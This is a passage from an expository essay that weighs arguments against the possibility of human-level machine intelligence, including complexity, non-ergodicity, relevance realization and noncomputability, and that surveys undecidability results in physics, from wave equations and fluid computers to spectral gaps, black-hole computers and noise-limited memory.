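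Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2024 that any one of these seven features is enough to make a system complex. That seems too strong if complex systems are supposed to be ones engineers can't model. A refrigerator is driven, because electricity keeps it from warming to room temperature, yet manufacturers predict its behaviour well. Simon applies the argument only to systems with all seven features, which is a fairer reading of it. But there is no theorem that such systems lack adequate models. The book relies instead on a long survey of cases in which known methods fail.

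The survey is impressive enough that Simon grants the point for the sake of argument. He was more doubtful a year earlier. *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) noted that exact solutions are unavailable even for three bodies attracting each other by gravity, but that NASA has still hit an asteroid with a spacecraft and changed its course. People often find good approximations when they have a reason to look for them. The example only partly answers Landgrebe and Smith, because they accept that a logic system can approximate the solar system well, and because asteroids do not change their roles or acquire new kinds of interaction.

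### What ergodicity means

Landgrebe and Smith call non-ergodicity the formal core of their case, because it bears on whether past data are a guide to the future.

Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Someone who rolls an ordinary die 6,000 times will get an average close to 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll once each. If instead half of the dice have a 1 on every face and the other half have a 6 on every face, and each person picks a die at random and keeps it, the process is not ergodic. The crowd's average is still about 3.5, but each person's average is 1 or 6, however many times they roll.

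The formal definition needs a set of possible states, a probability μ for each region of that set, and a rule T that takes each state to the next one without changing the probabilities. The system is ergodic if every region A with T⁻¹(A) = A has probability 0 or 1. Such a region is one that no path enters or leaves. In the example with the odd dice, "holding a die with only 1s" is a region of this kind with probability ½, so the process is not ergodic. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in an ergodic system, for almost every starting state x and any quantity f that has an average E[f],

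(1/n) [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] → E[f] as n grows.

The left side is the average over time along one path, and E[f] is the average over all states.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player tosses a fair coin each round, and their wealth is multiplied by 1.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails. The player's expected wealth grows by 5% per round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But if they win as often as they lose, their wealth is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 for every two rounds played, which is a loss of about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

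| Rounds played, starting with $100 | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of the middle player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, about 86% of players have lost money, and a few extremely lucky ones pull up the average.

The gamble is non-ergodic but very easy to model. Anyone who records the factors instead of the wealth will soon notice that there are two and that they come up equally often. Non-ergodicity alone therefore does not make a process impossible to model mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith recognise this, but warn that the example does not generalise, because real complex systems lack the recurrent patterns that make the gamble predictable. Their argument then depends less on non-ergodicity, which has an exact definition, than on a lack of recurrent patterns, which is much harder to establish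 for something like human behaviour.

### Why training data might never be enough

Developers train a model f by reducing its average error on n examples,

(1/n) [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

where yᵢ is the right answer for input xᵢ and ℓ measures how bad the model's answer is. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the proportion of mistakes. The standard guarantees that the model will do about as well on new cases assume that the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the training examples. A fraud detector that learned from last year's bank transfers has no such guarantee once criminals change their methods.

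Landgrebe and Smith think that wherever human intelligence is at work, people and their surroundings keep producing situations that no earlier sample represents, so a model in use will always face cases outside its training distribution. On their view, good results in training and testing therefore don't guarantee good results later. Their favourite example is conversation. If each speaker has a thousand sensible things to say at every turn, four turns allow a trillion conversations. They conclude that there is no distribution from which developers could sample adequate training material.

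The second edition adds what Landgrebe and Smith call practical intelligence, which unconsciously guides most of what people do. They hold that nobody could ever supply training data for it.

They are right that there is no guarantee, and shifts of this kind do cause failures in practice. But the lack of a guarantee does not mean that a system will fail, and the number of possible conversations is little evidence that it will. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and a child who has practised a few hundred sums can add nearly any of them, because the sums share a pattern. Success in new situations depends on whether they have enough in common with old ones, which we can't learn by counting them.

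Human brains are also shaped by the past, through natural selection in environments that no longer exist and through each person's limited and unrepresentative experience. No theorem guarantees that people will cope with what comes next, yet they often do. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as this ability, but their definition doesn't explain it. If people cope because some patterns from the past still hold, a machine might learn those patterns too. Otherwise, Landgrebe and Smith need to say how people do it.

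### The arguments from coping and from emulation

Simon finds two separate arguments in Landgrebe and Smith's work. The first comes mainly from an article they wrote in 2021, and concerns the complex systems around us:

1. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computer model.
2. People cope.
3. If brains are computers, people cope if and only if their brains adequately and synoptically model some of these systems.
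4. So brains are not computers.

The second argument concerns the brain itself. It involves whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a brain's workings in software:

1. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computer model.
2. Brains are among them.
3. If brains have no such model, nobody can emulate them faithfully enough for whole brain emulation.
4. If nobody can emulate brains that faithfully, brains are not computers.
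5. So brains are not computers.

Simon uses "brains are computers" to mean that computations in the brain explain human-level intelligence. In his 2023 review, he gives versions of both arguments whose conclusion is the one that matters for forecasts, that general machine capability is impossible.

Simon's objection to the coping argument is that "cope" can mean two things. If it means doing as well as somebody who had adequate models of the complex systems around them, people do not cope. Most investors fail to beat the market, and election winners are usually muddling along like everybody else. People do cope in the sense of getting by with rules of thumb, a few precautions and some luck, but the argument doesn't show that a computer would need adequate models to do the same, since it could use rules of thumb too.

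Simon adds that complexity does not explain success. A hurricane is complex and chaotic, but it soon dissipates. An organism has to harness any chaos inside it, and Simon finds it hard to think of a better way to do that than computation.

Landgrebe and Smith responded in 2024 that the coping argument is Simon's and does not appear in their book. They agreed that it is flawed, but pointed out that a flaw in one argument does not show that brains are computers. Simon does not claim that it does. Their own definition of general machine intelligence, though, requires a machine to cope with the world only about as adequately as people do, so a machine that coped as imperfectly as people do would qualify.

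### Copying a brain or matching its abilities

Simon sees a similar ambiguity in the emulation argument. Emulating a brain could mean copying a particular person so exactly that the copy makes every choice the person would make. This may well be impossible if brains are chaotic, but on this reading the fourth premise fails, because a machine could be intelligent without copying anyone exactly. Emulation could also mean building another system with human-level intelligence. The third premise then fails, because someone can build a new example of a kind without being able to predict an existing one, just as researchers can simulate a realistic hurricane without knowing which houses a real one will hit.

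Artificial neural networks are also hard to copy exactly. Without knowing a network's exact parameters, nobody can build a copy that always agrees with it, because a slightly stronger connection could change an important decision and everything that follows from it. Being hard to copy is therefore not a sign that a system has abilities computers lack.

Simon draws an analogy with the SP-1200, a sampler that hip-hop producers used in the 1980s. It could place drumbeats only at fairly coarse intervals, so it could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer. People used it to make music that was different from a drummer's, though a sceptic might have said that it could not make music. To show that machines cannot be intelligent, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that what a simulation leaves out is essential to intelligence and not just a peculiarity of human intelligence.

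Landgrebe and Smith might say that the complexity itself is essential. Simon considers this possibility in his review and replies that digital systems can also have the features on the list. When developers train a neural network, its parameters keep changing and different layers take on different roles. The process is also non-ergodic, since it can settle into one of many arrangements and never leave. Landgrebe and Smith deny that this makes such a system complex. In their view, a logic system can produce output that resembles a complex system's without becoming one. They may be right, but a machine whose answers were close enough to an intelligent person's across the full range of tasks would have general capability whatever kind of system it was.

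### Whether the models have to be perfect

Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, has made the most detailed case that the book sets too strict a requirement for human-level machine intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* distinguishes simulating a system, which requires only the same outputs for the same inputs, from emulating it, which also requires the same internal steps. The book's premise is that engineering human-level intelligence requires emulating the human neurocognitive system in software. Rapaport replies that most AI researchers want only the right results. People also differ greatly in intelligence, so a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

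Rapaport also argues that useful models have to leave things out. He takes this from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote in 1985 that a creature that ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed to act. People function with very incomplete models of the world, even though they miss puns and misjudge emergencies, and Rapaport asks why a machine should have to do better.

His other main objection is that the book claims a mathematical impossibility without proving one. It gives the halting problem as an example of such an impossibility, but it contains no comparable proof about complex systems, so it shows at most that no known mathematics can model them. Rapaport compares the book's argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. Landgrebe and Smith say that modelling complex systems would take a bigger mathematical advance than the invention of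 calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled such an advance out. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either, and that even great physicists can be wrong about what their successors will discover.

Landgrebe and Smith answered that nobody knows how to model intelligence at any level of exactness, so their argument does not depend on demanding a perfect model. They say scientists cannot even explain how a parrot looking for food masters a situation it has never met before. They also think no new mathematics will capture irregular processes, because human mathematical ability has biological roots and can capture only regularities.

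The first part of this answer is fair. Their definition of an adequate model allows any error that does not matter for the model's purpose, so Rapaport goes too far when he says that by "adequate" they mean perfect. The second part is a conjecture about human psychology. It could be true, but unlike the undecidability of the halting problem, it has not been proved. It also leaves open how much of intelligent behaviour is regular.

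Landgrebe and Smith now acknowledge that language models are computable partial models of a complex system, and that these models get syntax mostly right. The remaining dispute is about how much partial models can do. Engineers also make things work without a full theory of them. Landgrebe and Smith pointed out in 2024 that nobody has a mathematical model of how friction slows a car's tyres, and that tests of a machine need not be mathematical. Developers of neural networks similarly train a network, test it and change it without first writing down a model of the abilities they want.

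Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion depends on the premise that matching human abilities requires an adequate model of a whole brain or of its surroundings. Showing that nobody can predict a brain or a society in detail is not enough to establish this premise. Their opponents can accept that such predictions are impossible, but must still defend the claim that partial models can become good enough at everything people do, including dealing with the unexpected. No theorem establishes either claim. The opponents' claim can be tested, and Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail when the tests contain genuinely new material.

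### How organisms pick out what is relevant

If useful models leave most things out, something has to determine what they include. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that no algorithm fully captures how living things do this. Relevance realization is their name for picking out the few features of a situation that matter from an endless number of others.

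They distinguish small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as a game of chess, somebody has fixed the possible moves and the goal in advance. Organisms live in a large world, where nobody has. Someone who wants to prop open a door might use a shoe, a dictionary or a bag of rice, and no list could include everything that would work. The argument is then:

1. An algorithm can solve a problem only if the problem has a definite goal, a definite set of actions and a definite range of possibilities to search.
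2. In a large world, nobody can list the relevant features beforehand, because they change with the situation and have no property in common.
3. An algorithm could try to work out which features to consider, but that is another problem, which needs a definite range of possibilities of its own, and so on without end.
4. Organisms do pick out what is relevant.
5. So they do not do it purely by running an algorithm.

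Jaeger and colleagues argue that rules of thumb do not solve the problem, because the organism first has to recognise which rule suits the situation.

Their own explanation starts from the fact that organisms have to keep making themselves. A cell's enzymes produce the materials from which the cell makes more enzymes, and if this stops, the cell dies. Things matter to an organism because they help or hinder its survival. An algorithm has nothing at stake, and its goals come from outside. Jaeger and colleagues think that even bacteria realize relevance. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison because bacteria with this habit survived.

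The bacterium shows how the regress in the third step can end. It never searches for the features that matter, because natural selection built the response into its ancestors. Training can similarly build responses into a machine, which can then refine them with experience. Jaeger and colleagues would object that the machine's way of framing problems still comes from outside, but a bacterium did not choose its inheritance either. The remaining difference is that the bacterium has a life to preserve, and it is not clear why that should make it better at noticing what matters. A machine that picked out the relevant facts in a legal case as well as a good lawyer would be just as capable even if the goal of winning were its client's and not its own.

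Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic relevance realization to some extent, but claim that the imitation will always be incomplete. They compare this incompleteness to Gödel's theorem, but the comparison is an analogy, and they do not derive a specific task at which every algorithm must fail.

Jaeger and colleagues also draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no algorithm can completely capture a system whose parts all produce one another. If Rosen was right, organisms would be a counterexample to the bold physical Church-Turing thesis. But in 2009 Matteo Mossio and colleagues showed how to simulate Rosen's model of a cell in the lambda calculus, a formal language of Church's that is equivalent to Turing machines. Jaeger and colleagues reply that a program which refers to itself differs from a cell whose parts physically build one another. They say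 that none of the cell's parts can work until the others are there, a problem that a program does not face. They conclude that the real issue is whether anyone can completely formalise life, not whether life is computable. A simulated cell does not build a real one, but this would limit what machines can do only if thinking well required the thinker to build its own body.

### A possible non-algorithmic part of the mind

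A more tentative proposal returns to the possibility that cognition involves something noncomputable. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, start from agency, the ability to decide for oneself what to do. They argue that if every step in a brain follows computably from the step before, nobody ever makes a decision, and the experience of deciding must be an illusion. They suggest that living things may have come to exploit some noncomputable feature of the physical world, and that this could separate real agents from mere mechanisms.

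They support the suggestion with an experiment by Garvie and colleagues, who used simulated evolution to design robot controllers. The process worked directly on a physical chip, changing the properties of its transistors and the connections between them. The resulting circuits guided robots by sight, but they relied on subtle electrical effects peculiar to that chip. They worked much less well on another chip, or even on another part of the same one. The researchers also analysed the circuits and wrote algorithms that should have been equivalent, but these did not produce the same behaviour.

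The device in this experiment works although nobody has an adequate model of it. The obvious explanation is that the researchers' algorithms left out some electrical effects that obey ordinary physics, so the result is not evidence of noncomputable behaviour. The experiment also counts somewhat against Landgrebe and Smith, because blind trial and error produced a working controller that its makers could not model.

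Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands raise several difficulties for their own proposal. An organism has to respond reliably to stay alive, and algorithms describe reliable responses well, so any noncomputable component would have to be very small. They also note that nobody has proved that undecidability exists in nature, since every proof about a physical model relies on something infinite. They find it implausible that organisms solve problems no Turing machine can solve. Their clearest example of physical noncomputability is the unpredictability of events such as radioactive decay, which a machine with a noise source can match.

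It is also hard to see how a noncomputable component would help with agency. If a random event in someone's brain tipped a choice one way, the choice would be less their own. Many philosophers think that people decide freely when they act for their own reasons, even if those reasons have causes, and on that view a genuine agent can have a computable brain. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands hold that purely mechanical systems can be intelligent and pursue goals but never really decide anything. Even if they are right, they do not identify a task that a machine would fail because it cannot really decide.

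## Whether nature contains noncomputable behaviour

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands noted that every proof of undecidability in a physical model relies on something infinite. Since 1981, mathematicians and physicists have published such results for waves, moving particles, fluids and crystals. The infinite quantity can be the sharpness of a wave, the precision of a particle's position, the size of a material or the running time of a computer. The difference matters because a result that requires infinite time or an infinite material has no bearing on whether a computer could simulate a brain.

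### A wave with a noncomputable height

In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a noncomputable solution of the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation, which describes sound, among other things. A program can calculate the height of their starting wave at any point, to any accuracy. For sound, "height" means how far the pressure is above its average. One unit of time later the wave is still continuous, but no program can calculate its heights.

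A simplified version, with a wave that looks the same in every direction, shows how this happens. Let F(r) be the starting height at distance r from the centre. Suppose that the wave starts from rest and travels one unit of distance per unit of time. The height at the centre at time t is then

u(0, t) = F(t) + t F′(t),

where F′ is the slope of F. At time 1 the height is F(1) + F′(1). The part of the wave that started at distance 1 reaches the centre from all sides at once, and this focusing turns its slope into a height. We therefore need a function F that is computable but whose slope at 1 is not:

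1. Run all programs side by side, and list them in the order in which they stop.
2. When program number p stops, as the nth on the list, make F a little steeper near r = 1. The extra slope is 2^−p at r = 1 and falls to zero within a distance of 2^−n on either side.
3. This changes no height by more than 2^−n, because the extra slope covers such a short distance. A program can therefore calculate F to any accuracy by waiting until enough programs have stopped and ignoring the rest.
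4. The extra slopes at r = 1 add up to Ord's uncomputable number, whose binary digits record which programs halt.

If program 3 is the 50th to stop, it adds 1/8 to the height at the centre at time 1 but changes the starting heights by no more than about 10⁻¹⁶. To calculate the height at the centre, we would have to know whether each program will ever stop.

### Why the effect disappears for smoother waves

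The slope of this starting wave is continuous, but its curvature is unbounded near r = 1. If we knew that the curvature never exceeded some number M, the average slope between 1 and 1 + h would differ from F′(1), the slope at 1, by at most Mh/2. A program could then calculate F′(1) to any accuracy by making h small enough, so the height at the centre would be computable.

Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong proved a general version of this in 2002. A program that receives the slopes of the starting wave as well as its heights can compute the later heights. They also showed that the later wave is computable if errors in the wave and its slopes are averaged over space rather than measured at the worst single point.

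An average is also closer to what instruments measure. In the example, program 3 produces a spike at the centre about 10⁻¹⁵ units wide, which is roughly the size of a proton if the unit is a metre. A detector of any fixed size would respond noticeably only to the first few dozen programs on the list, and a computer can calculate their effects.

No one could use the wave as a computer either. An engineer who set every starting height correctly to within 10⁻¹⁶ could still be wrong about the height at the centre by 1/8 or far more, because ripples too small to notice can have steep slopes. Pour-El and Richards later proved that, for a broad class of linear equations, some computable starting state leads to a noncomputable one exactly when arbitrarily small starting errors can have unlimited effects.

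The choice of measure matters for fluids too. *On Computability of Navier-Stokes' Equation* (2015) studies the linear part of the equations for a viscous fluid, which governs very slow flows. A program can compute how such a flow changes, given a carefully chosen encoding of the fluid's velocities and errors averaged over space.

### A Turing machine in the digits of a coordinate

In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore described a single particle, moving in three dimensions, whose position at any given time is computable but whose long-term future is undecidable. Each time the particle crosses a certain flat surface, it completes one step of a Turing machine. The digits of its x and y coordinates on the surface store the tape, and the region it crosses stores the machine's internal state.

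For example, let the digits of x be the symbol under the head followed by the symbols to its right, and let the digits of y be the symbols to its left, nearest first. Suppose that the machine reads a 1, writes a 0 and moves right:

| | Under the head and to the right | To the left, nearest first | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.1011 | 0.10 |
| After | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

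The new x is 10x − 1, which removes the digit just read, and the new y is y/10, which puts the new 0 in front of its other digits. If the machine had written a 1, the new y would be (y + 1)/10. The choice of formulas depends only on the machine's state and the first digit of x, so a few rules are enough for the whole machine.

Each further cell of tape needs ten times the precision, because the kth digit of x changes the particle's position by 10^−k. If the surface is a metre wide, the tenth cell corresponds to a distance the size of an atom. The 35th corresponds to 10⁻³⁵ metres, which is less than the Planck length, below which physicists doubt that distance means anything. With binary digits and no noise disturbing the particle, the limit would be about 116 cells, enough for 14 letters of ordinary computer text.

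A designer can avoid fine digits by storing the tape in large numbers, but then the particle needs unlimited room. If the last cell takes a millimetre and each earlier cell takes ten times the space of the next, 31 cells need about 10²⁷ metres, more than the width of the observable universe. *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* (2026) lists such a result by Daniel Graça and Ning Zhong, who showed that smooth equations in two dimensions can simulate a Turing machine if the space is unbounded.

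If one region of the surface stands for "halted", the particle enters it if and only if the program halts. No program can therefore determine, for every starting position, whether the particle will ever enter that region. This question is undecidable even for someone who knows the starting position exactly, unlike prediction in a chaotic system, which fails because nobody can measure the starting position well enough. Someone who knows the exact position could still calculate where the particle will be after a thousand crossings, or a trillion.

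Other questions about long-term behaviour are undecidable too. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) shows that no program can determine, for every system in a class defined by fairly simple equations, whether all starting states eventually settle at the same resting point.

These proofs use equations designed to compute, so they do not show how common such behaviour is in equations that scientists use for other reasons. *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* examines that question for the logistic equation, a simple model of population growth.

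### Fluids that compute

Moore's rule for the particle stretches the surface tenfold in one direction and squeezes it tenfold in the other, so areas stay the same. Similarly, the volume of any portion of an incompressible fluid stays the same as it flows. Moore asked in the early 1990s whether a fluid could compute.

Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas showed in 2021 that an ideal fluid can simulate a Turing machine. Their flow obeys the Euler equations for an incompressible fluid with no viscosity, and it is steady, so the velocity at each point never changes. *Universality in Computable Dynamical Systems* (González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2025) explains the method. The construction first uses Moore's digit encoding to turn each step of the machine into an area-preserving rearrangement of a disc. It then builds a three-dimensional flow that carries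 every point of the disc around a loop and back to its rearranged position. Finally, it defines distances in the space so that the flow satisfies the Euler equations.

A particle's starting position then encodes a program and its input, and the particle reaches a certain region exactly when the program halts. The last step of the construction is the least physical, because real fluids flow in ordinary space. *Computability and Beltrami fields in Euclidean space* removes this problem by finding steady Euler flows that compute in ordinary space, but those flows have infinite energy.

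Viscosity might seem to prevent all this, since friction smooths out fine detail. Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing Complete Navier-Stokes Steady States via Cosymplectic Geometry*, proved that it does not always do so. The Navier-Stokes equations for a viscous fluid are

∂X/∂t + (X·∇)X − νΔX = −∇p and div X = 0,

where X is the velocity, p the pressure and ν the viscosity. The term νΔX represents friction within the fluid. Dyhr and colleagues use flows for which ΔX is zero everywhere, so the friction term vanishes however large ν is. They then embed a Turing machine in such a flow by changing the geometry of the space, generally by a large amount.

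The result depends almost entirely on the geometry of the space. In a flat box whose opposite faces are joined, the only flows of this kind have the same velocity everywhere, and they cannot compute anything. UPC's *Fluids such as water, air and volcanic lava can have unpredictable trajectories*, a news item from the university that led the study, therefore has a misleading title. The theorem shows that viscosity does not prevent such flows from computing in some specially shaped spaces, but it does not show that lava computes.

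In October 2026, OpenAI released a construction that works in flat space. According to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), the construction turns any program and input into a smooth force on a viscous fluid that starts at rest in a box with its opposite faces joined. The force stops changing after time 1, and the flow stays smooth forever. A marked particle enters a fixed region if and only if the program halts.

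It is easy to make a fluid follow almost any path if we can choose the force. We can pick a velocity field U that satisfies div U = 0 and starts from rest, and define the force as

f = ∂U/∂t + (U·∇)U − νΔU.

U then satisfies the Navier-Stokes equations with constant pressure, because f makes up any difference between the two sides. Xie points out that the difficult part is keeping the force well behaved. In one version, the force fades faster than any power of time, and the particle keeps computing by making ever smaller movements.

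The construction also has to deal with erasing. Two particles in a smooth flow never merge, but two configurations of a Turing machine can lead to the same next configuration, for example when the machine writes a 0 over either a 0 or a 1. The solution, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1973, is to record every step so that the computation can run backwards. That record needs more digits as time passes, so even a program that uses little tape needs ever greater precision. Xie notes an admission in the OpenAI papers that the computation allows no error in the particle's position.

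The force has to push each part of the fluid in exactly the right way, so the force encodes the program, much as the cylinder of a music box encodes a tune. The result is therefore less surprising as physics than it sounds, although it removes the need for a specially shaped space.

### Tao's fluid machine and the 2026 singularities

Many mathematicians became interested in fluid computers because of a different question, whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2016 Terence Tao proposed causing this with a machine made of moving fluid. The machine would build a smaller, faster copy of itself, transfer its energy to the copy and stop, and the copy would do the same. If each generation took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into a finite time.

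Tao designed parts for a self-copying machine made of fluid. According to Scientific American, one gate pumps energy from one region of the fluid to another, and a second rapidly exchanges energy between two regions once the energy in a third region passes a threshold. Five gates form the machine, but it works only in what the magazine calls a toy universe, where fluids follow a modified version of the Navier-Stokes equations.

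Tao's plan does not depend on the halting problem, because Tao needed one reliable program, whereas an undecidability proof concerns all programs at once. A fluid can also compute without blowing up. Some steady flows compute, and because a steady flow does not change over time, its speeds cannot grow.

Two proofs in 2026, both heavily reliant on AI, showed that solutions of the real Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, and neither appears to use a fluid computer. In September, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructed a singularity in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force. The singularity forms in a shrinking vortex, where fluid spirals inward and flows out along the axis. If τ is the time left before the singularity, the vortex's radius is proportional to τ^(1/2) and its highest speeds to τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and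 0.01. So each time τ falls by a factor of 100, the radius shrinks tenfold and the speeds grow slightly more than tenfold. The energy of the vortex's core still falls towards zero, because its volume shrinks so quickly.

Around the vortex, small ripples carry momentum between regions so the outside force can stay smooth. The paper mentions Tao's modified equation as earlier work, but its own fluid has no gates and stores no program.

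In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that blow-up can happen without an outside force. Their flow starts smooth and confined to a bounded region (*On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations*, 2026). Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, considers this version harder and more interesting than the one with a force. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof begins with a numerical approximation to a flow that keeps turning into a smaller, faster copy of itself, and then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. This resembles the self-replicating machine in outline, but Tao's summary does not mention computation by the fluid.

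A third method adds ever finer ripples to an existing flow, as Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. Alpöge and Buckmaster used this method for simpler fluid equations.

A singularity is not a noncomputable value. The flow is smooth at every earlier time, and the November proof starts from an approximation that an ordinary computer calculated. Neither proof determines whether a program could predict blow-up for every starting flow. Even if no program could, the undecidable question would be about a flow's whole future, like the question of whether Moore's particle ever reaches a region.

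The singularities also occur where the equations no longer describe real fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that a real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so near the singularity we would have to follow individual particles. Water's viscosity gives a rough estimate that the vortex would be as narrow as a molecule about 10⁻¹³ seconds before the singularity. By then it would be moving faster than sound travels in water, so it would no longer be reasonable to treat the water as incompressible either.

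Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also says there are no immediate practical consequences, because fluids consist of molecules. Shortly before the proofs appeared, Tao (2026) wrote that settling the question would not radically change how scientists model weather or climate.

### Materials with an undecidable spectral gap

The spectral gap of a material is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. It strongly affects how the material behaves near absolute zero. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no program can always determine whether a material has a gap from a description of how its neighbouring particles interact.

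The proof uses an infinite square grid of particles. Each particle has a finite but very large number of possible states and interacts only with its nearest neighbours, in the same way across the grid. For each whole number n, the proof defines an interaction for which the material has a gap if a universal Turing machine halts on input n, and no gap if it runs forever.

The interaction makes the lowest-energy state form a pattern of squares of many different sizes, and each square contains a record of the machine running for a time that depends on the square's size. If the machine halts, every sufficiently large square incurs an energy penalty, which removes the low-energy states that would otherwise fill the gap. The machine reads its input, n, from the digits of a number in the interaction, so the strength of the interaction must be exactly right.

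Noncomputability here requires an infinite grid, because a finite grid has a finite list of energies, and a program can calculate their differences to any accuracy. That calculation would often be intractable, since even a 10-by-10 grid of particles with two states each has 2¹⁰⁰ possible configurations, or about 10³⁰.

The proof does give physicists a practical reason to be careful when extrapolating from small samples. A grid might show no sign of a gap at any size they can examine, then develop one at a much larger size. No program can calculate, for every n, a size by which the gap must have appeared if it ever will. If one could, we could find out whether the machine halts by checking a grid of that size.

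### Computers near black holes

Relativistic computers, such as the black-hole design that Gandy's theorem does not cover, go further than the other systems because they would *answer* halting questions. They rely on the fact that, in general relativity, two observers can measure very different amounts of time between the same events. Itamar Pitowsky and Mark Hogarth described suitable spacetimes around 1990, and in 2002 Gábor Etesi and István Németi proposed using a rotating black hole:

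1. A computer stays outside the black hole and runs the program in question.
2. If the program halts, the computer sends a signal into the black hole.
3. An observer falls in and approaches an inner boundary, the inner horizon. The whole future of the outside world passes before the observer gets there.
4. If the observer has received no signal by then, the program never halts.

The computer would have to run forever, with unlimited memory and energy, and the black hole would have to last forever too. According to standard theory, black holes slowly evaporate, although one with the mass of the Sun would take about 10⁶⁷ years. Light from outside also gains energy without limit as it approaches the inner horizon, which would probably destroy the observer and may destroy the horizon. Even if all of this worked, the observer could never send the answer back out.

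### Which physical thesis each result threatens

These systems depart from reality in different ways, and they would refute different forms of the physical Church-Turing thesis if they existed as described.

| System | What goes beyond computation | Unphysical ingredient | Theses at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour-El and Richards's wave | A height at a definite time and place | Unlimited sharpness and a detector the size of a point | Bold, super-bold |
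| Moore's particle | Whether it ever enters a region | Unlimited precision | Super-bold |
| Steady Euler flows | Whether a particle ever enters a region | Unlimited precision, with a tailor-made space or infinite energy | Super-bold |
| Steady Navier-Stokes flows | Whether a particle ever enters a region | Unlimited precision and a tailor-made space | Super-bold |
| OpenAI's forced flow | Whether a particle ever enters a region | Unlimited precision and a tailor-made force | Super-bold |
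| Cubitt and colleagues' materials | Whether there is a spectral gap | An infinite grid and exact interactions | Super-bold |
| Black hole computer | It answers halting questions | An endless computer and a lasting, stable black hole | Modest, bold, super-bold |

The undecidable questions about the particle, the fluids and the materials concern unlimited time or size. These examples don't contradict the bold thesis, because a program can simulate the particle and the fluids for any finite time, and calculate the gap of any finite grid, to whatever accuracy we choose. More such examples, such as ones in more realistic fluids, would strengthen only the case against the super-bold thesis.

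Of these systems, only the wave has a noncomputable value at a finite time in ordinary space, which is what a sceptic about digital machines needs. It would not refute the modest thesis, because nobody could prepare the starting wave accurately enough to compute with it. A black hole computer would refute all three theses, but only in a setting unlike anything in a brain. Michael Nielsen's bit-flipping quantum operation is no more relevant to the brain, because nobody has found a physical process that performs it.

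A sceptic who claims that physics gives brains such an advantage would need a noncomputable effect like the wave's that remains when a detector or neuron averages over a small region. Nobody has found one in an accepted physical theory. But physicists still lack a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, and Penrose expects to find such an effect there.

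## Whether noncomputable behaviour survives noise and finite memory

Moore's particle stores its tape in the digits of its position, so a random nudge that changes the tenth digit also changes the tenth symbol on the tape. Every real system has some noise. If noise always destroys the fine detail that noncomputable behaviour depends on, nobody should expect such behaviour in a brain, even if it occurs in the equations.

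### How much a noisy system can remember

Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2015), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, propose that a physical system's memory limits what it can compute. They define memory as the most information that the system can carry from one moment to the next. If we learn the system's present state, we usually become less uncertain about its next state, and this reduction, in bits, is the information carried forward. The memory is the largest possible value of

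H(next state) − H(next state, given the present state),

where H measures uncertainty. The maximum is over all times and all probabilities that the present states might have. A device with N possible states has a memory of at most log₂ N bits.

A continuous quantity might seem to have infinite memory, because its digits never end. Suppose, though, that a point moves about on an interval of length 1. At each step a fixed rule moves the point, and then noise puts it at random somewhere in a stretch of length ε around the place where the rule sent it. If a point is equally likely to be anywhere in a stretch of length L, the uncertainty about its position is log₂ L. The point's memory then follows in three steps:

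1. If we don't know the present position, the next one could be anywhere in an interval of length 1. The uncertainty is at most log₂ 1, which is 0.
2. If we know the present position, we know the next one to within a stretch of length ε. The uncertainty is log₂ ε, which is negative because ε is less than 1.
3. The difference is 0 − log₂ ε, or log₂(1/ε) bits.

If ε is one in a million, the memory is about 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million positions in the interval. Making the noise a thousand times smaller adds only ten bits. With ε at one in a million, Moore's particle would have about 20 binary digits of usable tape in each coordinate.

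### The space-bounded Church-Turing thesis

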